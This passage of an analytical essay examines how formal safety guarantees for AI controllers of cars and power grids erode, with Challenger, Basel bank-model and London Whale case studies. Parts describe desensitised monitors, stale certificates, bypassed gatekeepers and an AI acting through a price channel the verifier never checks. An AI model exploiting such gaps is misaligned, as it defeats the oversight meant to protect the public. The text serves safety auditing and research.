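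Other researchers have adjusted the rule itself. Chai, Zeng and colleagues (2020) observed that the rule's long following distances reduce traffic efficiency, and proposed a modified version for adaptive cruise control. Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, replaced the maximum acceleration in the formula with the car's actual acceleration a moment earlier, and added a gap for when the cars are stopped. They tested the result on 6,146 car-following episodes recorded in Shanghai, including 223 near-crashes. Cars using the modified rule drove faster and closer together than those using the original. They also did better than the human drivers. With one of the two controllers tested, the average minimum time to collision in most of the near-crashes rose from 1.65 to 4.08 seconds.

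That is good evidence that the modified rule would improve on human driving in similar traffic, but weaker evidence about the worst case. The original theorem covers a car that accelerates as hard as it can during its reaction time, while the modified formula accounts only for the acceleration the car had a moment earlier. The old proof therefore no longer applies unless the controller also prevents the car from accelerating harder than that.

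Taking the numbers from ordinary traffic raises a similar problem. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety*, by Huang, Elli and colleagues, proposes a method for calibrating RSS on recordings of everyday driving. *SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting how nearby vehicles will move, infers limits on acceleration and braking from their past trajectories, partly to avoid excessive caution. The theorem requires the hardest braking that might ever occur, but recordings mostly show ordinary braking because emergency stops are rare. A sample of calm traffic could therefore make B too low and the gap too short.

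Regulators who set such values also have to consider traffic. *Impact of automated driving regulations on traffic flow* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2024), a study led by the European Commission's research centre, notes that new international rules for automated driving were written with a focus on safety and little attention to efficiency. The rules still affect traffic flow, for example by setting a critical distance for changing lanes.

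### Leaving the conditions the proof covers

An operator can loosen a guarantee just by using the system where the proof doesn't apply. Koopman and colleagues list ways in which the assumptions behind RSS can fail on a real road. Brakes can overheat, a wet road can suddenly freeze, and a falling boulder can stop the car in front faster than any brakes could. If a company sends cars certified for dry roads out in the snow, the specification, world model and certificate all stay the same, so an auditor would have to compare the cars' journeys with weather records to find the problem.

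The formula's proof also makes a less obvious assumption, that the front car can brake harder than the rear one. Koopman and colleagues found that if a car with excellent brakes follows an old lorry, the formula can miss a collision that happens while both are still braking. It compares only where the two vehicles would come to rest, so it can treat the car as safe for stopping behind the lorry even when the two would collide before then. They derived an extended formula for such cases.

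The plan to divide the road into segments would make the boundaries explicit, which should help an auditor. But the car would then need to decide which segment it was in. If it mistook an icy road for a dry one, it would apply a valid proof to the wrong road. An operator who wanted shorter journeys could also make the car slower to switch to its icy-road settings.

### Weakening the enforcement

Even if the specification and the world model are sound and the operator stays within their limits, the guarantee still depends on the monitor, the certificate and the gatekeeper.

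The monitor can become less sensitive. Suppose the grid's monitor reads a line's temperature every five minutes, and each reading has an independent, normally distributed error. A threshold of two standard deviations above the world model's prediction will produce about 2,400 false alarms a year, while a threshold of three will produce about 140. Every false alarm brings in expensive local power stations, so the operator has good reason to prefer the higher threshold. But if a fault makes the line run one standard deviation hotter than predicted, the higher threshold will increase the average time before the monitor reacts from about half an hour to more than three and a half hours.

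Carmakers already face this choice with automatic emergency braking. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) explains that manufacturers tune these systems to brake very rarely for a car that isn't there, partly because a needless emergency stop could cause a rear-end crash. They accept that the systems will miss more real dangers as a result. The paper proposes a system that brakes earlier and more gently. A false alarm would then do less harm, so manufacturers could make the system more sensitive. A cheaper backup would help a grid operator in the same way.

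An auditor could see the changed threshold in the monitor's settings, but the monitor's record could be misleading. If the backup took over 2,400 times last year and 140 times this year, the AI would appear to have become much more reliable.

A certificate can also go out of date. If the operator retrains the AI and keeps the old certificate, the proof remains true of a controller that is no longer running. Verifying the new version may take weeks, and until then the operator must keep using the old version, switch to the backup or run the new version without a proof. The auditor could detect an unproven version by comparing a hash of the certified software with a hash of the software in use.

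This problem is smaller if a gatekeeper checks each action separately. The RSS distance rule, for instance, applies to any driving software, so an update to that software doesn't weaken the guarantee. New tyres or worn brakes might, because they change the values that go into the formula. The auditor would therefore also need to know when the operator last tested the equipment.

Finally, people can bypass the guarantee. Under the 2018 *Vision Zero* proposal for human drivers, the system would brake until the car stopped, the gap became safe again, or the driver switched it off. *Vision Zero* expected that only the few drivers who wanted complete control would switch it off, accepting a higher risk of an accident. On a grid, staff might need a manual override to deal with a fault in the gatekeeper. If they start using it to get profitable instructions through, they are bypassing the guarantee.

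An AI might also have a channel that nobody thought to check. Suppose the gatekeeper examines every instruction to power stations and batteries, but the AI can also set the price customers pay to charge their cars. A sudden price cut could overload a line, just as a bad instruction could. The auditor could find an override by comparing the commands that the power stations received with those that the verifier approved. But the price cut would be in neither list, so to find it the auditor would have to ask what else the AI can influence.

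### Specifications that were weak from the start

An auditor who compares old and new versions of a specification assumes that the old one was strong. That may be a poor assumption if AI wrote it. Dalrymple's original plan for ARIA proposed that AI write specifications and human experts audit them. Research on AI-written verified software suggests that these specifications would contain many weaknesses.

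Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an existing method for generating verified code and ran it on a standard set of programming problems. The verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the samples, but 94.7 per cent of the accepted samples had no postcondition. Vempaty and colleagues attribute this to the format of the prompt, and caution that their check alone cannot establish that a specification is meaningless. Their own system requires every component to refer to a separately written specification. Even so, 11.5 per cent of its verified samples failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8 per cent on another.

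Silva and colleagues examined 3,910 verified programs from two benchmarks for AI-generated specifications and found that 85 per cent had weak specifications, meaning ones that allow two different outputs for the same input. This standard is strict, because some tasks have more than one right answer. But in one subset, 70.2 per cent of the specifications labelled strong in the benchmark were weak by this standard.

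Two other studies support the same conclusion. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave language models incorrect programs and asked for specifications. The models produced a well-formed specification that matched the original requirement for only about a quarter of the programs. In the Dafny sample from *claimcheck* (2026), every example that the researchers had labelled defective still passed verification.

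Ordinary tests can catch many of these weaknesses. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026) reports that two language models, used together, successfully annotated 98.2 per cent of 110 Dafny programs. Weak postconditions consistently made the accompanying tests fail, even when the code had passed verification.

A more demanding check is to attack the specification. *SWE-Proof* (2026) used an AI agent to write programs designed to satisfy a specification without doing the job. Two such programs exposed a flaw in an early version of one specification. The agent then submitted twenty candidates against the repaired version. Nineteen reached the verifier, and none exposed a flaw. An auditor of a grid controller could similarly search for a dangerous plan that the verifier would accept.

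These results come from software, most of it short exercises, and a specification for a power grid would get far more attention. Still, the results show that a high rate of successful proofs is weak evidence that the specifications are strong.

### Does a guarantee only move the trust elsewhere?

Some critics doubt that a guarantee about the physical world can be worth much even if nobody loosens it. Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, the software-testing library that Silva and colleagues used to look for weak specifications. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argued that researchers who build a world model, a specification and a verifier have only "moved it around a bit", where "it" is the original problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather researchers spent the time working out directly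 what could go wrong. He supports formal verification as one method among several, and objects mainly to exaggerated claims for it.

Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, has replied to this and similar criticisms. She agrees that a guarantee is about a model and that no model is perfect. But she thinks the model can leave a lot uncertain as long as it is sound, meaning that its claims are true. For example, it might state only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If the model allows for everything the real system could do, and perhaps for some things it couldn't, a proof of safety in the model will also hold for the real system. A monitor and a backup controller provide further protection in case the model is wrong.

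Ammann adds that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least written down where people can inspect them. She recommends it for well-understood systems such as electricity grids, but considers it unsuitable for making chatbots safe. Hatfield-Dodds was not persuaded. He thought the monitoring was an excellent idea, but said it would be pointless if anyone really believed they had a guarantee, and asked to see a working demonstration.

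The remark about monitoring seems too strong, because a guarantee that depends on a model is more useful if something checks the model. Ammann also has the stronger argument about explicit assumptions, because anyone who can read the RSS parameters can see that b has risen from 4 to 6 and ask why.

But her reply relies on a cautious model, and in the RSS example the cautious assumptions require about 40 more metres of road per car. An operator who has to leave that extra space every day has a reason to look for evidence that the model is too pessimistic, and much less reason to look for evidence that it is too optimistic. Even if every new measurement is accurate, the model may gradually lose the margin that made it sound.

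## How do careful organisations come to accept departures from their own safety limits?

The operator in the economic examples chose to loosen the cap because the income from doing so exceeded its share of the blackout costs. But an organisation can also lose a safety margin without anyone deciding to give it up. The best-documented case is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members.

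The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years reconstructing the decisions that led to the Challenger launch, and called what she found the "normalization of deviance". In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), she explains that NASA's engineers and managers kept finding evidence of a problem, but together came to view it in a way that let them carry on as if nothing were wrong.

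### The O-ring record

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, the second as a backup. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found in 1986 that neither NASA nor its contractor, Morton Thiokol, had expected hot gas to touch the rings, let alone burn them, so in effect no erosion was acceptable.

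The first warning came in a 1977 pressure test. Thiokol had calculated that the joint would close more tightly when the motor fired, but in the test it opened by up to 0.052 inches (1.3 millimetres), which weakened the seal. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, pressed for a redesign and in one memo called Thiokol's defence of the joint "completely unacceptable". NASA kept the design, with larger rings and thicker shims to tighten the fit.

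Gas first eroded a ring in flight on the second mission, in November 1981, to a depth of 0.053 inches. No later flight eroded a primary ring in these joints more deeply, yet nobody mentioned the damage at the next flight readiness review, the series of meetings that approved each launch. A year later, Marshall's managers accepted that the backup ring might not seal once the joint had opened. The shuttle programme's rules required a backup, so NASA waived the requirement in March 1983, less than a week before the sixth mission. Two NASA officials told investigators that the waiver was issued so that the mission could fly, but the official who signed it denied any connection.

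After a mission in February 1984 damaged two more rings, NASA relied on a calculation and a laboratory test from Thiokol. According to the calculation, a jet of gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. In the test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed. Marshall recorded in its problem-tracking system that erosion was therefore no obstacle to future launches. The acceptable amount of erosion had risen from zero to 0.090 inches, with a margin of about 5 per cent.

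Further tests suggested that a ring could lose 0.125 inches and still seal. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, told the Commission that this left a safety factor of two and a half, because the worst erosion in these joints had been 0.053 inches. In an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman, one of its members, objected to this use of the term. He argued that if a new bridge cracks under the load it was built to carry, the design has failed, even if the crack goes only a third of the way through the beam. The O-rings had no safety factor in that sense, because the design didn't allow for any erosion.

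The damage grew worse in 1985. In January the shuttle flew with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch so far. Soot got past two primary rings, and heat reached a backup ring for the first time. Thiokol judged the condition "not desirable" but "acceptable". An 18-page analysis mentioned the cold, but the one-chart summary that reached the most senior reviewers left out the temperature.

In April a primary ring in a different joint, at the rocket's nozzle, lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. The 0.090-inch prediction had assumed the ring would seal. Mulloy imposed a "launch constraint", a formal status for problems serious enough to stop a launch, and then waived it for each of the next six flights.

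NASA and Thiokol blamed the nozzle failure on a leak test that had missed a faulty seal, so they raised the air pressure used in the test. They knew that higher pressure could blow holes in the protective putty and let hot gas through to the rings. After an earlier increase, the share of flights with nozzle-ring problems had risen from 12 to 56 per cent. After the new increase, it reached 88 per cent.

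On the evening of 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast for the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings were at 53°F or warmer. The Commission heard that NASA's Mulloy objected to Thiokol proposing a new launch criterion the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing ones. Thiokol's managers left the conference call for half an hour, then came back and recommended launching. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, had changed his mind during the break. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," he testified. Thiokol had needed to show at every earlier review that the boosters were safe, but that night its engineers thought they had to show that the boosters would fail, and they couldn't.

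The 24 successes were weaker evidence than they seemed. Even if each launch had a 1-in-25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be better than one in three. The temperature records contained stronger evidence. That night the managers looked only at the flights with damaged rings, which had launched at temperatures from 53 to 75°F, and saw no link with temperature. The Commission included the undamaged flights and found that all four flights at 63°F or below had suffered damage in the joints between segments, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four of the coldest flights being among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300.

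### Cheating or following the rules?

The Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risks apparently because they had got away with it before. Vaughan at first thought much the same. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls that she took the disaster for a typical case of misconduct, in which managers knowingly broke rules to meet a schedule.

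Vaughan abandoned that theory after about a year. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how she checked three of the most controversial apparent rule violations against NASA's own procedures and found that the managers had followed the rules each time. At NASA, a waiver was a signed document granting an exception after an extra review, but members of the Commission had taken "waiving" a launch constraint to mean ignoring it. NASA also required engineers to judge the remaining risks acceptable before every launch, so the phrase "acceptable risk", which had astonished Feynman on the booster charts, appeared on charts for other parts of the shuttle too. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves produced the earlier assessments that supported flying.

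Vaughan's explanation has three parts. The first is precedent. Damage appeared irregularly, engineers usually found a local cause and fixed it, and several flights without damage often followed. They judged each new incident against what they had accepted before, so the amount of damage they accepted could grow without any single large step. The second is the working culture. NASA had won funding for the shuttle by promising frequent, economical flights, and its engineers had been trained to regard compromises between cost, schedule and safety as normal. Following every procedure also reassured them that their conclusions were right. Vaughan calls the third "structural secrecy". Senior reviewers knew about the erosion, but they depended on summaries from the people who had already decided it was acceptable.

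Her statement that nobody broke any rules seems too strong. The Commission cited a NASA requirement to report launch constraints to the next level of management, which never heard about this one. It also quoted a 1980 letter that kept a constraint in force until someone had solved the problem or had good reason to conclude it would not recur on the coming flight. Mulloy testified that he checked whether the damage was still within past experience, which is a much easier test to pass. Still, a manager who wanted to hide the danger would hardly have imposed a formal constraint.

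Others have objected that Vaughan leaves too little room for individual responsibility. Allinson, in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a critical review of her 1996 book on the launch, complains that she reduces the decision to business as usual. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who fought hardest against the launch, told her, "You make us sound like puppets." The objection is strongest for the night before the launch, when managers heard a specific warning and a clear recommendation to wait, and weaker for the preceding years, when Boisjoly himself had agreed that the risk was acceptable.

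The two accounts call for different remedies. A company that weighs the profit from breaking a limit against the expected penalty will respond to a larger penalty. Vaughan argues that punishment deters people much less when they believe they are complying. Dismissing the manager in charge leaves a successor under the same pressures, and a fine may make the organisation even shorter of money. She recommends matching goals to resources, sharing information more openly, and having regulators visit often enough to notice what insiders take for granted. She accepts that some organisations do weigh costs and benefits, but cites a study by Peter Grabosky of 17 cases of misconduct in public bodies, which found evidence that people had done so carefully in only two.

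Money plays a part in both accounts. Vaughan thinks schedule pressure affected what NASA's engineers considered reasonable before they consciously compared any options. The shadow price of a limit could affect an honest grid engineer in the same way. Making the operator liable for blackouts could therefore help even if nobody there is knowingly trading safety for profit, because someone would have a reason to ask whether the limit is strict enough.

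### Drifting towards a boundary

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, offers a more general model of this pressure. It pictures an organisation working inside three boundaries: beyond the first it goes out of business, beyond the second its staff have more work than they will accept, and beyond the third its work is no longer safe. Managers push for efficiency, which moves the organisation away from the business boundary, and staff look for easier ways of working, which moves it away from the workload boundary. Both pressures push it towards the safety boundary. *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity that explains the model, adds that nobody knows exactly where the safety boundary is, so people have to act on where they think it is.

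A formal guarantee would set a precise limit, such as 1,000 megawatts on the hypothetical power line, but the line might actually sag too far or trip at a somewhat higher or lower load. An AI that runs the line at its limit more often leaves less room for that error than human dispatchers who stay well below the rating.

Scott Snook, a former US Army officer, described another kind of drift in *Friendly Fire* (2000). In April 1994 two American fighter jets shot down two American army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Snook found that each group had gradually adapted its written procedures to suit its own work. He called this "practical drift". Helicopter crews, for example, had got used to entering the no-fly zone before the fighters had swept it. These habits did little harm on ordinary days but became deadly when groups that rarely worked closely together suddenly had to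 depend on one another, because each expected the others to be following the original rules.

The same could happen around a verified controller without anyone changing the specification. Suppose the proof relies on a world model in which control-room staff respond to an alarm within five minutes. After hundreds of false alarms, the staff start waiting for a second alarm before they act. The engineers who maintain the proof work in another building and still assume five minutes. Both groups may believe they are acting responsibly, and neither will learn about the mismatch until a real fault needs a quick response.

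### Applying the idea to AI developers

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply Vaughan's idea to the companies that build the most advanced AI. They compare Challenger with the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. At Three Mile Island, they write, operators had used informal workarounds for minor faults for so long that they were poorly equipped to recognise a serious accident. They draw four mechanisms from the three cases and from earlier research on organisational failure.

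The first is production pressure. They argue that people at AI companies who want to delay a release now have to make the case for caution, much as Thiokol's engineers did. The second is false assurance from past success, when a company treats good benchmark scores and uneventful releases as evidence that its next, more capable model will be safe. The third is structural secrecy. Safety teams may discover problems but have no say in whether to release, and several safety researchers have left AI companies, complaining that they put products ahead of safety. The fourth is the erosion of independent oversight, since the companies write, apply and enforce most of their own safety policies.

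The evidence is strongest for the fourth mechanism, because anyone can check a published safety policy to see who has authority. It is weaker for the first, because Barkett and colleagues support their claim about the burden of proof with general works on AI competition rather than records of particular release decisions. They call their contribution mainly conceptual and acknowledge that the full evidence of normalization becomes available only after a disaster. What is visible now could equally come from companies learning as they go, though they suggest that the timing of policy changes might help distinguish normalization from learning. They also note that engineers can measure the erosion of an O-ring, whereas it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behaviour is a warning sign. AI companies know far more about this kind of risk than NASA did, but Barkett and colleagues doubt that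 awareness is enough.

They don't expect more rules alone to prevent normalization, because it works through people who follow the rules. A formal guarantee is also a rule, but a gatekeeper enforces it automatically.

### Would an explicit limit have helped?

Automatic enforcement should make some kinds of normalization harder. NASA had no fixed limit on erosion. It worked out a figure after the damage had appeared, and people decided in meetings whether each flight could go ahead. A verifier would reject a plan to send 1,010 megawatts down a line with a limit of 1,000, even if the line had carried that much a hundred times without trouble. To get the plan accepted, someone would have to change the specification or the world model, or bypass the gatekeeper.

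But an operator can change the specification through a careful, honest process and still come to accept departures from its original safety limits, as NASA did. Suppose it raises the line's 1,000-megawatt rating by 2 per cent after every year without a blackout. An engineer analyses each request, two managers sign it, and the system records the old and new values. After five such years the rating is 1,104 megawatts. An auditor who read the log would find five small changes, all documented and approved, as good practice usually requires. But if each review compared the new rating only with the previous one, nobody would have considered whether the full increase was safe.

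A year without a blackout is also very weak evidence. On the earlier figures, the line has about 3 overload hours a year under the strict cap and 150 under the loose one, but even with 150 it has a 97 per cent chance of avoiding a blackout that year. Suppose an engineer starts by thinking that 3 and 150 are equally likely. After one year without a blackout, the engineer should still put the chance of 150 at 49 per cent, and after ten such years at about 43 per cent.

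Counting the overloads would settle the question within months. A formal guarantee helps here because it provides a prediction to check. If the certificate implies about 3 overload hours a year and the line has had 40 by April, the world model is wrong. NASA also had a clear prediction, since the rings were designed not to erode at all. But when they did erode, the people in charge calculated how much erosion a ring could survive.

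A grid operator could do the same. It might point out that 150 overload hours had caused no blackout, conclude that the line tolerates overloads better than expected, and raise the cap to 5 per cent. The verifier would then issue a valid certificate for the existing level of overloading, which would no longer count as a departure from the limit.

### The problem of choosing cases after a disaster

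Investigators who search a complex system for accepted faults after an accident will usually find some. Vaughan criticised the Challenger Commission on these grounds. Of the fifteen working engineers on the conference call before the launch, the Commission took public testimony only from the seven who opposed launching. It also examined the risk charts for the boosters but not those for other components. More than 700 shuttle parts were in the same official danger category as the booster joints, and NASA had accepted anomalies elsewhere on the shuttle as well. Most of those decisions never led to a disaster, so an organisation's acceptance of a known fault is, by itself, weak evidence that an accident is coming.

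Vaughan's own study has the same weakness, since she too chose Challenger because it had exploded. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases show how these mechanisms operate, not how often they end in failure. They also cite a 2023 review by Nejc Sedlar, Amy Irwin, Douglas Martin and Ruby Roberts, which covered 33 studies from the oil and gas, nuclear, aviation, healthcare and rail industries and found consistent evidence of these dynamics in all five. The problem was therefore probably not peculiar to NASA. But the review collected studies that had applied the idea of normalization, and researchers tend to apply it where they already suspect a problem, so the review can't show how often organisations notice the drift and correct it.

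Surveys of ordinary workplaces avoid some of this bias because they don't start from a disaster. Germany's statutory accident insurers published one in 2006 about protective devices on metalworking machines, such as guards and the switches that stop a machine when someone opens its door. The insurers estimated that workers had disabled or bypassed more than a third of the devices, permanently or from time to time. Workers often did this because the devices slowed the work or interfered with necessary jobs such as setting up a machine and clearing faults.

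These devices automatically enforced limits as explicit as any formal specification, yet workers often bypassed the devices, without a boardroom decision or a catastrophic failure. The survey is better evidence of deliberate shortcuts than of Vaughan's gradual redefinition, since someone who tapes down a safety switch knows what the switch is for. But a new colleague who finds it already taped may learn that this is how the machine runs. Grid staff would have much the same reasons to bypass a gatekeeper that took several minutes to approve an urgent instruction or blocked routine maintenance.

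## What happened when firms supplied their own risk models or did their own checking?

The metalworkers who bypassed machine guards were getting round limits that someone else had set. The operator of a verified AI would have official influence over the limits themselves, because it would hold most of the data for the world model and might run the verifier. Regulators have given firms similar roles before. Since 2007 they have let large banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they need, and for decades the US aviation regulator has let aircraft makers' employees do certification work on its behalf.

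### Bank capital under Basel II

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders, who lose their money before depositors or taxpayers lose theirs. Banks usually want less capital than would be best for everyone else, so regulators set a minimum. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, agrees on the international standards. Its first agreement, in 1988, sorted assets into a few broad groups and fixed the minimum capital for each group. An unsecured company loan of €100 required €8 of capital whether the borrower was safe or risky, which gave banks a reason to lend to riskier borrowers at higher interest rates.

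Basel II let large banks use their own approved models to estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year. A formula then turned that estimate into a capital requirement. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) calculated that a German bank needs €5.19 of capital for every €100 it lends without security when the default probability is 0.38 per cent, the median in their data. At 0.54 per cent it needs €6.09. The requirement rises fastest with default probability among the safest borrowers, so a slightly lower estimate saves the most capital on loans to them.

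The regulator therefore kept control of the specification, while the bank supplied the world model. The bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years, and the supervisor examined the model before approving it. The bank also had to compare its estimates with actual defaults every year.

### What the German loan records revealed

Of the 1,603 German banks in the study, 45 adopted their own risk models, and those 45 held about half the loans. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans whose capital requirements depended on its own estimates and others whose requirements used fixed risk weights until the models for them were approved. The bank reported default estimates for both groups.

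Behn and colleagues compared default estimates for companies that had borrowed from two of these banks, one with an approved model for that loan and one without. Both banks estimated the chance that the company would default within a year, but only the bank with the approved model could lower its capital requirement by giving a low estimate. For the same company in the same year, the estimates that determined capital were 22 to 29 per cent lower than those that did not. The difference remained when the study allowed for some banks being more optimistic than others.

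The actual defaults went the other way.

| Loans from the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Capital depends on the bank's estimate | Capital weight fixed by rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The recession in these years does not seem to fully explain why the banks underestimated defaults. A model built on good years will underestimate defaults in a recession, but the gap lasted through the recovery, and the same banks did not underestimate defaults on the loans with fixed weights. The banks also charged higher interest rates on the loans they described as safer, which suggests that they knew more than they reported. This evidence is weaker, because the researchers had to infer the rates for a small part of the sample, and a bank can also charge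 more where it has less competition.

Behn and colleagues also found that banks with less spare capital, which had more to gain from reporting low risks, gave lower estimates than better-capitalised banks for the same company in the same year. The gap between estimated and actual default rates was widest among the loans that banks rated safest, where lowering the estimate reduces required capital most. The average estimate for those loans was 0.06 per cent and the actual default rate was 0.53 per cent. Some of that ninefold difference would appear even if banks reported honestly, because the loans with the lowest estimates are more likely to include ones that a bank underestimated by chance. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between banks. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, 76 per cent more than they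 had to hold.

There was little sign that banks doctored the figures, since estimates for existing borrowers didn't change significantly when a portfolio moved to the new rules. The problem was mostly in new lending. By 2010, banks were underestimating defaults by about one percentage point more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks had less reason to record unfavourable "soft" information, such as a loan officer's doubts about a company's managers. The approved models were better than the unapproved ones at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who wouldn't, but the banks' estimates were too low overall.

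*Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CEPS, describes a Basel Committee exercise in which 32 large banks assessed the same hypothetical loans. For a bank with a capital ratio of 10 per cent, the choice of model alone could move the ratio by as much as two percentage points in either direction. The European Central Bank later spent five years re-examining the models of the banks it supervises. It made more than 5,000 findings and raised the risk-weighted assets calculated by those models by about 12 per cent, but large differences between banks remained.

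### The London Whale

The German banks' estimates drifted across thousands of loans. At JPMorgan Chase in 2012, a single model change halved the measured risk of a whole trading operation. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reconstructed the episode in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013).

JPMorgan measured trading risk by value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only one day in twenty. A limit on value-at-risk has the same form as the overload cap on the invented power line, but in dollars instead of megawatts. The firm's model determines which positions are within the limit.

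The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its spare deposits, had a limit of $95 million on its measured risk. In January 2012, the office's credit trades in London pushed it over that limit and the whole bank over its own limit of $125 million. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary increase to $140 million. At the end of the month, the bank switched the office to a new model developed by one of the office's own staff. Measured risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach while the traders were still adding to their positions. The portfolio grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later. Other traders nicknamed the man behind the trades the London Whale because his positions were so large.

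The staff argued for the change because they thought the old model exaggerated the risk. But the new one ran on spreadsheets updated by hand, and JPMorgan's reviewers approved it after limited testing against past results. The bank's own investigation later found that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which halved the result. In May the bank went back to the old model and restated the office's average value-at-risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. By the end of the year the trades had lost at least $6.2 billion.

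The bank's regulator knew about the breach and the coming change of model but challenged neither. Another of JPMorgan's models had projected in February that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year, and a risk manager at the investment office dismissed the result as "garbage". People inside the bank were therefore quicker to doubt a model that gave an inconvenient answer than one that gave a welcome answer.

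The spreadsheet was not solely to blame for the loss. Value-at-risk estimates the loss on an ordinary bad day, so even a correct figure would not have predicted a loss that built up over months. The subcommittee also counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012, and the trading continued. Keeping the old model would have given staff one more warning when they were already ignoring several.

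### A floor under the models

The Basel Committee responded to the problem with capital models by limiting how much a bank could gain from them. Under the final Basel III agreement of 2017, a bank calculates its risk-weighted assets twice, once with its approved models and once with the standard weights that any bank can use. It must then hold capital against the higher of the first figure and an "output floor" set at 72.5 per cent of the second.

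In the Basel Committee's example, which Arnal and Lannoo reproduce, a bank has risk-weighted assets of 76 under its own models and 140 under the standard weights. The floor is 101.5, so at a capital requirement of 8 per cent the bank needs 8.12 of capital instead of 6.08. It would still need 8.12 if its models gave 60, so making them more optimistic saves no capital. A bank whose models give a figure above its floor can still save capital by lowering that figure.

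A regulator could set a similar floor for the safety margin that an AI operator calculates from its world model. On the invented power line at the 1 per cent cap, the model with normally distributed errors required a margin of 93 megawatts, and the worst-case bound required 398. A rule that the operator must keep at least 72.5 per cent of the worst-case margin would limit the flow to about 711 megawatts, however favourable the operator's model. If that model was right, the rule would cost nearly £12 million a year. Banks object to the output floor on similar grounds, saying that it penalises lending whose risk really is low.

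Even so, the Basel Committee's October 2025 assessment showed that its members had nearly finished adopting the floor, according to Eurofi (2026), a European think tank on financial regulation. The EU is phasing it in, from 50 per cent in 2025 and 55 per cent in 2026 to 72.5 per cent in 2030. At the 2026 level, the bank in the example has a floor of 77, just above the 76 from its models. Eurofi reports that the UK published its final rules in January 2026 and will apply them from January 2027. KPMG says the UK's phase-in will end in January 2030.

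In March 2026, US regulators instead proposed removing most internal models for credit and operational risk from the capital rules for the largest banks, while keeping them for market risk. Without those models, a general floor would have much less to restrain. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) pointed out in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that the plan had no deadline, and R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) still described the rules as proposals in July.

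The European Commission asked this year whether to lower the output floor from 72.5 per cent and whether to make some temporary exemptions permanent, although the floor has not yet fully taken effect. *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU’s output floor* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that France's banking supervisor wants permanent changes, while its Finnish and Dutch counterparts are resisting calls to relax the floor. Of the options under discussion, permanent exemptions would cut requirements the most by 2033, according to *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026).

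One of these exemptions allows a bank, until the end of 2032, to use a weight of 65 per cent in the floor calculation for a company without a credit rating, provided that the bank's own estimate of the company's default probability is no higher than 0.5 per cent. The floor is supposed to check the bank's model, but this exemption makes the floor depend partly on that model. It also applies only to low estimates, which is where the German banks' figures were furthest below the actual default rates. Arnal and Lannoo oppose weakening the floor and think that much of the industry's complaint comes from losing an advantage that some banks had treated as permanent.

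### The Boeing 737 MAX

In aviation, companies have done part of the checking as well as the modelling. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises manufacturers to appoint employees who examine designs and tests on its behalf. Boeing pays its appointees, but they represent the FAA in that role. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general.

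The MAX was an older aircraft with larger engines, which made it handle differently in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. Boeing's safety assessment described an early design in which MCAS acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres, needed signals from two kinds of sensor, and could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees.

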